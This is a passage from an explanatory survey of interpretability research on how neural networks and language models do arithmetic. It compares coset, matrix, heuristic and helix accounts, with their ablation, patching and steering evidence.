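
C is 0 when the neuron's input is constant within every coset, and 1 or more when dividing the group into cosets does not help to explain the input. For each neuron, they computed C for every subgroup (156 in S5, 1,455 in S6) and kept the lowest value. This value was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below one millionth for the vast majority of those. One neuron's value fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 over 30,000 training steps. Removing the neurons with values of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

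They also altered the networks to test whether the neurons work by cancellation. If they do, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin performance, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative sums. All of these predictions held. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the matrix account had not led anyone to expect the improvement from absolute values.

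### Why the same evidence fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, but the logits did correlate with characters. They explained this correlation as a side effect of counting cosets.

The trace of a matrix that shuffles a list is the number of items it leaves in place. The standard representation removes the direction in which all items are equal, which lowers the trace by 1. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of books that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. In the S3 example, the right answer matches ab on all three books and scores 2. The other swaps match on none and score −1, and the remaining candidates match on one and score 0. A network that only counted these matches and subtracted 1 would produce exactly the logits that the matrix account predicts.

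Stander and colleagues also argued that the two mechanisms could not be the same thing under different names, because S5 has 156 subgroups but only 7 irreducible representations. The output weights of neurons that tracked the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of closely related subgroups, which often share a representation. However, they could not explain under the coset account why each neuron used only one representation, even though the cosets of most subgroups involve several at once.

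### How the two accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on S5 and found that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly. In every network, the neurons depended on a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other or explains how the neurons work together.

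The explanation still needs a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. The three corners of an equilateral triangle are an example, since every rotation or reflection that maps the triangle onto itself moves corners to corners. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation of S5 has five vectors.

For the triangle, each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, P and Q. All the neurons for the representation share one direction in the plane, and a corner's value is its position along that direction. The neuron takes the value of the corner that a moves to P and subtracts the value of the corner that b moves Q to. If ab moves Q to P, these are the same corner and the difference is zero, as in the coset account. A corner's position along a direction is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, as the matrix account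 requires. When the neuron fires, its output weights lower the logits of answers that would move Q to P.

Suppose the three corners have the values 1, 0 and −1. Summing the nine neurons, one for each choice of P and Q, gives the right answer a score of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 each and the other three −1 each, whatever a and b are. This small network is exact, yet the traces of 2, 0 and −1 explain only 80% of the variance in its scores. So characters may have fitted the S5 logits imperfectly partly because the networks were computing something slightly different, and not only because ReLUs multiply imprecisely.

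The ρ-sets also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation of S5 much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, even though both use matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete set needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Part of this structure now has a theoretical explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same group's work on modular addition, proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, for any finite group. The neuron's coefficients for a and b form two rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector, and its output coefficients are proportional to the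 product of these matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relation in their trained networks. The proof covers networks that are trained on the whole table and square each neuron's input. Squaring supplies products directly, because (x + y)² contains 2xy, so the proof does not explain how ReLU networks come to use cosets.

### Testing the accounts with guarantees

Wu and colleagues repeated the coset experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets in any useful way. The table compares their accuracy with that of the S5 networks.

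| Change to the network | S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of ReLUs | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

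Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Replacing ReLUs with absolute values also reduced the loss in both. Wu and colleagues explain that a ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The half-input terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching to absolute values doubles the useful signal. The coset account passed experiments that could have refuted it, but these results did little to support it.

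Wu and colleagues then tested each account more strictly, by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on every pair of inputs. For the ρ-set account, they built an idealised network that follows the description exactly. Its margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than this difference.

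This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds to check all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. It requires the coset values to cancel but does not otherwise specify them, so the proof had to allow for bad choices. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it left the ReLU step unexplained. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, because their method may have been too pessimistic.

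The combined account guaranteed an average accuracy of only 50.4% across all 100 networks, although their true average accuracy was 100%. In 45 of them, the neurons did not share a single direction or some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they trained on S5. Their account failed for 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects.

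Multiplying matrices and eliminating cosets are both compact procedures that solve the task exactly, and ablations seemed to confirm each one. But they were incompatible accounts of what the neurons compute, so a tidy description was not enough to show which was true of the networks. There is also no agreed standard for settling such disputes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* says that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and proposes that two interpretations are equivalent only if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent.

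## The view that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

The networks in the previous two sections learned only the task under study, whereas large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin and colleagues provide the best evidence that these models use a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

### The models and the prompts

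The study covers four models released between 2021 and 2024: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt has four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", and the model must give the whole answer as its next token, with no written working. The operands run from 0 to 300, and division keeps only the whole-number part, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

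The models differ greatly in how well they do this.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two weaker models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, mean little because about half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly to find the circuits, so their account of these two models describes how they get a minority of sums right. Most of the detailed results concern Llama3-8B.

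### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues began by patching one attention head or one MLP at a time, for example with its output on "21 + 17 =" while the model was answering "226 - 68 =". If r is the right answer (158) and r′ is the answer to the other prompt (38), the effect of the patch is

effect = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where P is a probability before patching and P\* is the probability afterwards. Suppose a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and triples that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

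Only a few attention heads had a large effect. Three matter for all four operations, and they copy information to the equals sign from the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. The MLPs in the second half of the network had a strong effect at the equals sign. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

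To find where the answer first appears, they trained a simple classifier for each layer to read it from the model's internal activity. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the MLPs in those later layers must be producing the answer.

Each of these MLPs has thousands of neurons, but patching them one at a time showed that very few matter much. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 layers (about 1.5% of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in all) and replacing the other neurons' activations with their averages was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differ between operations, and the sets for two operations share on average only 54% of their combined members.

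### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of operands and calculated which number tokens its output weights favour. Many of the plots showed patterns a person can recognise at a glance. Some examples follow.

| Operation | The neuron responds when | Tokens it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | the sum is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
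| Addition | the sum has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Addition | an operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979 |
| Subtraction | the two operands are equal | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Subtraction | the result is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |

In most of these cases, the favoured tokens are plausible answers to the sums that activate the neuron. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons direct heuristics. The neuron that responds to remainders is an exception, because two numbers that each leave remainder 2 have a sum that leaves remainder 4. Neurons like this one, which depend on a single operand, often seem to supply information to later layers instead of directly promoting an answer, and Nikankin and colleagues call them indirect heuristics.

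Nikankin and colleagues used plots like these to define several types of rule. A rule can require an operand or the result to fall in a range, leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or match a pattern of digits. Another type requires the operands to be equal. The last type, used only for division, covers neurons that favour a few unrelated results.

An automatic procedure compares each neuron with each rule. If k prompts satisfy the rule, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and calculates what share of them satisfy the rule. For direct heuristics, it first multiplies the activity by how strongly the neuron favours the right answer. A share of at least 0.6 counts as a match, and one neuron can match several rules. For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 possible subtractions have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron matches that rule if at least 2,530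 of its 4,216 strongest prompts have results in that range.

By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the range 150 to 180 would score about 0.09, so it is very unlikely to reach the 0.6 threshold by chance. But half of all prompts have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 for that rule. Chance matches are also more likely because each neuron is tested against many rules, including 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the result. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating the rate of wrong matches by hand, since they had no independent way to know which rule a neuron follows.

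### How many weak rules give one answer

A simplified example shows how such rules could produce 158. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the logits of the answers it favours. One favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and the third those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so its logit rises by 3 and every other answer's rises by at most 2. Without the third rule, 158, 168 and 178 would tie.

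Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its rules in this way by zero-ablating neurons. In one experiment, they ablated all the neurons for one rule at a time and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not. The model had previously answered all of these prompts correctly. Accuracy usually fell further on the prompts that satisfied the rule, whereas it should have fallen equally on both groups if the labels were meaningless. The average drop on the prompts that satisfied the rule was 29 percentage points, from 95%.

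The model therefore still answered about two-thirds of the affected prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that satisfy their rule, so they contribute less than their label suggests. Each prompt also satisfies several unrelated rules, and the neurons for the other rules still support the right answer.

In the other experiment, the researchers removed the neurons that best matched the rules a particular prompt satisfies. In all four models, accuracy dropped far more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules the prompt does not satisfy. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because they chose the neurons using only the numbers in the prompt and the rule labels, and correctly predicted which removals would do the most damage.

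### Why the model sometimes fails

Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for Llama3-8B's wrong answers, using 50 prompts that the model answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly.

Weak support for the right answer explains the model's errors better than a shortage of applicable rules. The prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which contradicts the idea that too few rules apply to them. However, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts, which fits the idea that matching neurons respond too weakly or do too little to favour the right answer. This small average difference does not explain individual errors.

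### How the rules develop during training

Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic, but its developers published copies saved throughout training. Nikankin and colleagues studied copies from step 23,000, the earliest that performed well at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

The rules built up gradually. At each stage, an average of 79% of the rule-following neurons' total contribution came from neurons that already followed the same rule as in the finished model. The rest came from rules that later became unimportant. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt's rules reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate mechanism that the rules later replaced. In the modular addition network, by contrast, the Clock took over from memorised answers. However, the analysis cannot rule out a different mechanism before step 23,000.

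### The conclusion and its limits

Nikankin and colleagues place their mechanism between an algorithm and memorisation. They argue that the model memorises each rule but can combine rules to answer sums it has never seen. They suggest that improving arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture instead of adjustments to a finished model. They also say models may learn simple strategies early in training and then fail to move beyond them.

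"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" acknowledges that people defined the rule types by looking for patterns they could recognise. A neuron that follows an unfamiliar rule would either go unclassified or receive the label of the nearest familiar one. The 9% of neurons that matched none of the rule types had no clear pattern that the researchers could see, but they might still follow heuristics. The models studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition requires separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

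The account also has an important gap. Labelling a neuron as one that fires when the result is a multiple of 8 does not explain how the neuron gets information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first layer that respond to features of single numbers, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8, and suggest that later neurons build on these, but they did not trace the steps in between. A rival account, in which the same models add numbers by placing them on a helix, is largely about those steps.

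### Later evidence

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle an arithmetic problem when its format changes. Llama-3-8B answered 75% of multiplications correctly when they were written in symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. They identified the important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, between 100 and 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model.

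They then took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The result shows that these neurons carry the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence that they work by rules, because copying the right answer from the successful run should work however the model found it.

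The rule labels varied more across formats than the neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped much more than expected by chance. For addition written in symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels described the result rather than the operands. Most of the heuristics therefore leave unexplained how the model obtains information about the result.

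*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* found signs of heuristics in multi-digit multiplication. Models quickly learned the first and last digits of the product but struggled with the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, whereas a middle digit depends on many digits at once. The models learned fastest where shortcuts using only a few input tokens were available, which is not what one would expect if they had learned the general method.

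Sasaki and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close. For close lengths in metric units, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity over the other. The true difference explained only 2%. The cues often conflict in these cases, and if the model converted both lengths to the same unit, we would not expect its preference to follow them.

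*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the neurons exist but disputes that they form an unordered collection. The researchers looked for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In one example, they gave the model 347 + 231 = 578 to solve, but replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with the units digit from the second sum and the other digits from the first.

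In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, so the effect does not depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. They conclude that models use a structured process and not merely heuristics. A rule such as "the tens digit of the sum is 6" could be part of that process.

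The groups that Baeumel and colleagues found are much less compact than the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues, however, and include on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer. The main experiments also used only sums without carrying, where the digits can be added independently. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carrying use the same mechanisms, but separate groups for each digit do not by themselves explain carrying, which links one digit to the next.

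### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, extends the idea from arithmetic to everything that neural networks do. It defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. One heuristic might respond to "Michael Jordan" by adding the information that he is a professional basketball player. Another might detect a dog's ears and snout in an image and strengthen the network's representation of a dog.

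The title refers to two claims. "All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of how neural networks compute, and that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. The author does not deny that networks can plan or search, but expects heuristics to do the planning. "All you need" means that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The author is less confident of this second claim.

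Part of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. One of its neurons fires when a player has just moved to square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the other player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. It does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

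The author warns that such evidence is biased because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures. The same concern applies to the arithmetic study, where the researchers searched for rules they had already recognised by eye.

A more basic objection is that the thesis makes no testable predictions. The author admits that a large enough bag could reproduce almost any computation, which makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable. The definition adds to the problem because it counts any arithmetic or true-or-false operation as a heuristic, so every step of column addition or of the Clock would qualify. Nikankin and colleagues make a much narrower claim that could have been proved wrong, for instance if removing a prompt's matching neurons had done no more damage than removing others.

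The author replied that the thesis does make one falsifiable claim, that people will be able to understand networks once they have broken them down into heuristics. A critic answered that this does not follow from the rest of the thesis, since a single logic gate is easy to understand but a computer built from millions of them is not. The author responded that automated tools could help with interpretation, that people would rarely need to understand so many heuristics at once, and that the bag would at least be easier to understand than the original network.

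The critic also proposed ways to make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers. The author preferred to gather more evidence before adding such limits, but accepted that the hypothesis made few concrete predictions so far.

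## The view that language models add by trigonometry

The heuristics account does not explain how later neurons get information about a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed an answer in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied largely the same models and concluded that language models place each number on several circles at once and add numbers with a version of the Clock. They could not observe the step that adds the angles, but a later study of one model traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer.

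### Fast and slow waves

Ordinary addition has no modulus, so it is simpler to describe a circle by its period, T, the number of steps it takes to go round once. The number a sits at angle 2πa/T. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one point, so a number's position shows only its last digit. On a circle of period 2, even numbers share one point and odd numbers share the opposite one. Adding angles still works on these circles, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the same is true of remainders after division by other periods.

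Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such Fourier features in GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly, and then measured how each layer changed the logits of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of every number near 108. Others raised the logits of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8. A wave with a long period is enough to favour the numbers near 108, but favouring every even number requires a wave of period 2.

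To test whether the model needed both slow and fast waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered each kind out of its attention and MLP layers. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the slow waves (periods above about 10) and to 27.1% without the fast ones. The errors were consistent with the two kinds of wave having different roles. Answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit when the MLPs lost their slow waves, and were off by less than 6 when attention lost its fast waves.

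The fast waves came from the model's original training on text. A copy of GPT-2-XL that learned only addition, starting from random weights, had none and reached 94.4% accuracy. Its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained the same way. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

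### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without extra arithmetic training. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a short instruction to each prompt because it improved the results considerably. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far worse in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and prompts without an instruction.

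They proposed that the model's internal activity for a number a has the form

helix(a) = C · B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

B(a) contains nine values, one for a straight line and two for each of four circles. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activity at each layer, that converts these values into the 4,096 numbers GPT-J uses at each token position. With only one circle, the formula would describe a corkscrew, on which increasing numbers go round the circle as they move along the line. Here, all four circles share the line. The number 17 is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle, position 7 on the period-10 circle and position 17 on the period-100 circle.

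Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activity and found that periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They were more cautious about long periods, and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for several replacements.

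| Replacement for the first number's activity | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activity for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Real activity, reduced to nine main directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine powers of a | 3.09 |

The nine main directions are a demanding comparison because the activity varies most along them. The helix did better than they did with the same number of values, recovering 86% of the full effect. Most of this came from the circles. Fitting the helix to numbers in a random order eliminated the effect, so the formula does not fit just any data.

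Outside addition and subtraction, the helix did worse than the nine main directions when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0. This suggests that the model represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Adding along a straight line would need no trigonometry, but it doesn't explain GPT-J's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's number representations, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the fit. Yet adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors can change the answer, whereas circles with short periods place them far apart.

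### The four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely because its neurons are simpler than Llama's. They divide its work into four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

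Patching supports this division. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these 20 mainly carried the helices for a and b, five passed the helix for a + b to the output, and four did some of both. At the last position, the nine-value helix for a + b fitted some layers better than 27 main directions did. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 resembled this helix increasingly closely, and from layer 19 onwards the MLPs acted more directly on the answer.

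Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at individual neurons. About 1% of them, 4,587 in all, were enough for the model to answer 80% of the test prompts when the rest had their average activity. For each of these neurons, they fitted the weighted sum that it computes before applying its nonlinear function:

N(a, b) = Σ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,T cos(2π(t − dₜ,T)/T),

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for the four periods. That gives 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to describe its response to 10,000 sums. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones retained about 75% of the performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on the terms in a and b, and those in later layers on the terms in a + b.

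The formula describes each neuron's input but does not explain how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b, the step that would make the method a Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the addition identities for sines and cosines, but write that "we do not know the exact mechanism." They acknowledge that the Pizza shows a network can combine circles in many ways. Their evidence that all three models use the Clock is a helix for a + b at the last position, but any method that wrote its answer on circles would produce the same evidence.

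GPT-J's mistakes fit the view that it adds using circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as they would be if the model were doing column addition and forgetting to carry. Circles make the errors easier to explain, because numbers that are 10 apart occupy the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle with period 100 and on the straight line.

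The evidence was weakest for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. A helix for a + b explained less of its activity than it did for the other two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the model probably used a modified algorithm.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the same model using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also asked about weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

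To find the month six months after August, Llama3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that the model would instead start at August and move half a turn, as the Clock algorithm would with a modulus of 12.

#### Searching for the sum

Feucht and colleagues located this computation with a method called distributed alignment search. The model's activity at one position is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the method looks for a small set of directions in it, a subspace, that holds one particular piece of information. If h is the activity on the current prompt and s is the activity on another, the researchers replace h with

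h + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀh),

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies the part of s that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest of h alone. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the transplant has the intended effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

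In problems about months, eight directions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, transplanting the starting month produced the expected answer in 93.4% of test cases, and transplanting the number of months did so in 97.5%. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while transplanting a subspace for the resulting month worked in 85.2% of cases. The same change happened in layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although in ordinary addition the two numbers were harder to separate beforehand.

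Feucht and colleagues found a 12-month circle at the position of the month's name throughout the layers, but could not reliably find one at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP in layer 18 had combined the inputs. The model also made most of its errors when the answer passed the end of the year. If it were adding on a 12-month circle, going from November to March would be no harder than going from January to May.

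#### Exchanging sums between tasks

Training R to produce a certain effect may find directions that the model does not normally use to produce it. Transplants between tasks are a stronger test because Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task.

Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. Results copied from addition produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, copying worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own.

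The reverse transplant copied activity from "six months after August" into an addition, and the model answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Activity from two questions with the answer September produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other, so the model had not yet discarded the extra year. When the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the transplant still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

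Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The circles they found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle, which would also make them hard to distinguish.

The numbering of weekdays was less consistent. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums from weekday questions into additions, the answers fit a numbering in which Monday is 5. In another experiment, the results were best when they counted Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

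#### Working out 6 + 8

To find the circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear formulas, called probes, to predict the sine and cosine of a sum from the model's activity during ordinary addition. They tried every period from 1 to 150 and chose the six above. The same probes also found circles in the model's activity on questions about months, weekdays and hours.

The model has to do a small modular addition on each circle. The table shows how this works for 6 + 8, with 0 at an angle of 0 degrees.

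| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, ... |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, ... |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, ... |
| 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14, 64, ... |

There is no separate step for carrying. Adding the angles for 6 and 8 on the circle of period 20 gives the angle for 14, not 4, even though neither number has a tens digit.

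The circle of period 50 is enough to single out 14, because the sums in the questions about months only go up to 36. As in the modular addition network, the other circles widen the margin between the right answer and its neighbours. Suppose each candidate c scores cos(2π(c − 14)/T) on every circle and all five circles count equally. The right answer then scores 5, and 13 and 15 each score 2.06, a gap of 2.94. Without the circle of period 2, the right answer would score 4 and its neighbours 3.06, a gap of only 0.94.

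Feucht and colleagues saw a similar effect in the model. Two neurons in layer 18 respond to whether a sum is odd or even, and setting both to zero shifted probability from the correct month to the months on either side.

#### Steering the answer

Feucht and colleagues also moved the model's activity to a chosen point on each circle. For a target sum n, they set its coordinates to

(10r cos(2πn/T), 10r sin(2πn/T)),

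where r was its original distance from the centre. Four months after March is July, because 3 + 4 = 7. Steering the sum to 6 should make the model answer June.

On average, steering worked for all four tasks, although the probes were trained only on addition. Results for individual prompts were much noisier. Steering succeeded for most targets on the question about seven months after January, but largely failed on the one about three months after January. It also required the tenfold increase in r. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The experiment shows that later layers can read a sum from these circles, but activity ten times its usual size is weak evidence of how much those layers normally rely on the circles.

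#### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the subspace holding the result of an addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These 28 included all the important neurons for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours.

The next table shows accuracy when the researchers zeroed either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP. They left the rest of the model intact, and the questions about months, weekdays and hours covered at most one full cycle.

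| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's effect on these tasks. But accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Keeping only the 28 mainly hurt performance on additions of two large numbers, perhaps because the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

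The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. A neuron whose activity repeats every five numbers also writes to the circle of period 5, and the groups write in directions perpendicular to one another. Within a group, each neuron adds an arrow with a fixed direction and a length that depends on its activity. The sum of these arrows points roughly at the right answer on that circle.

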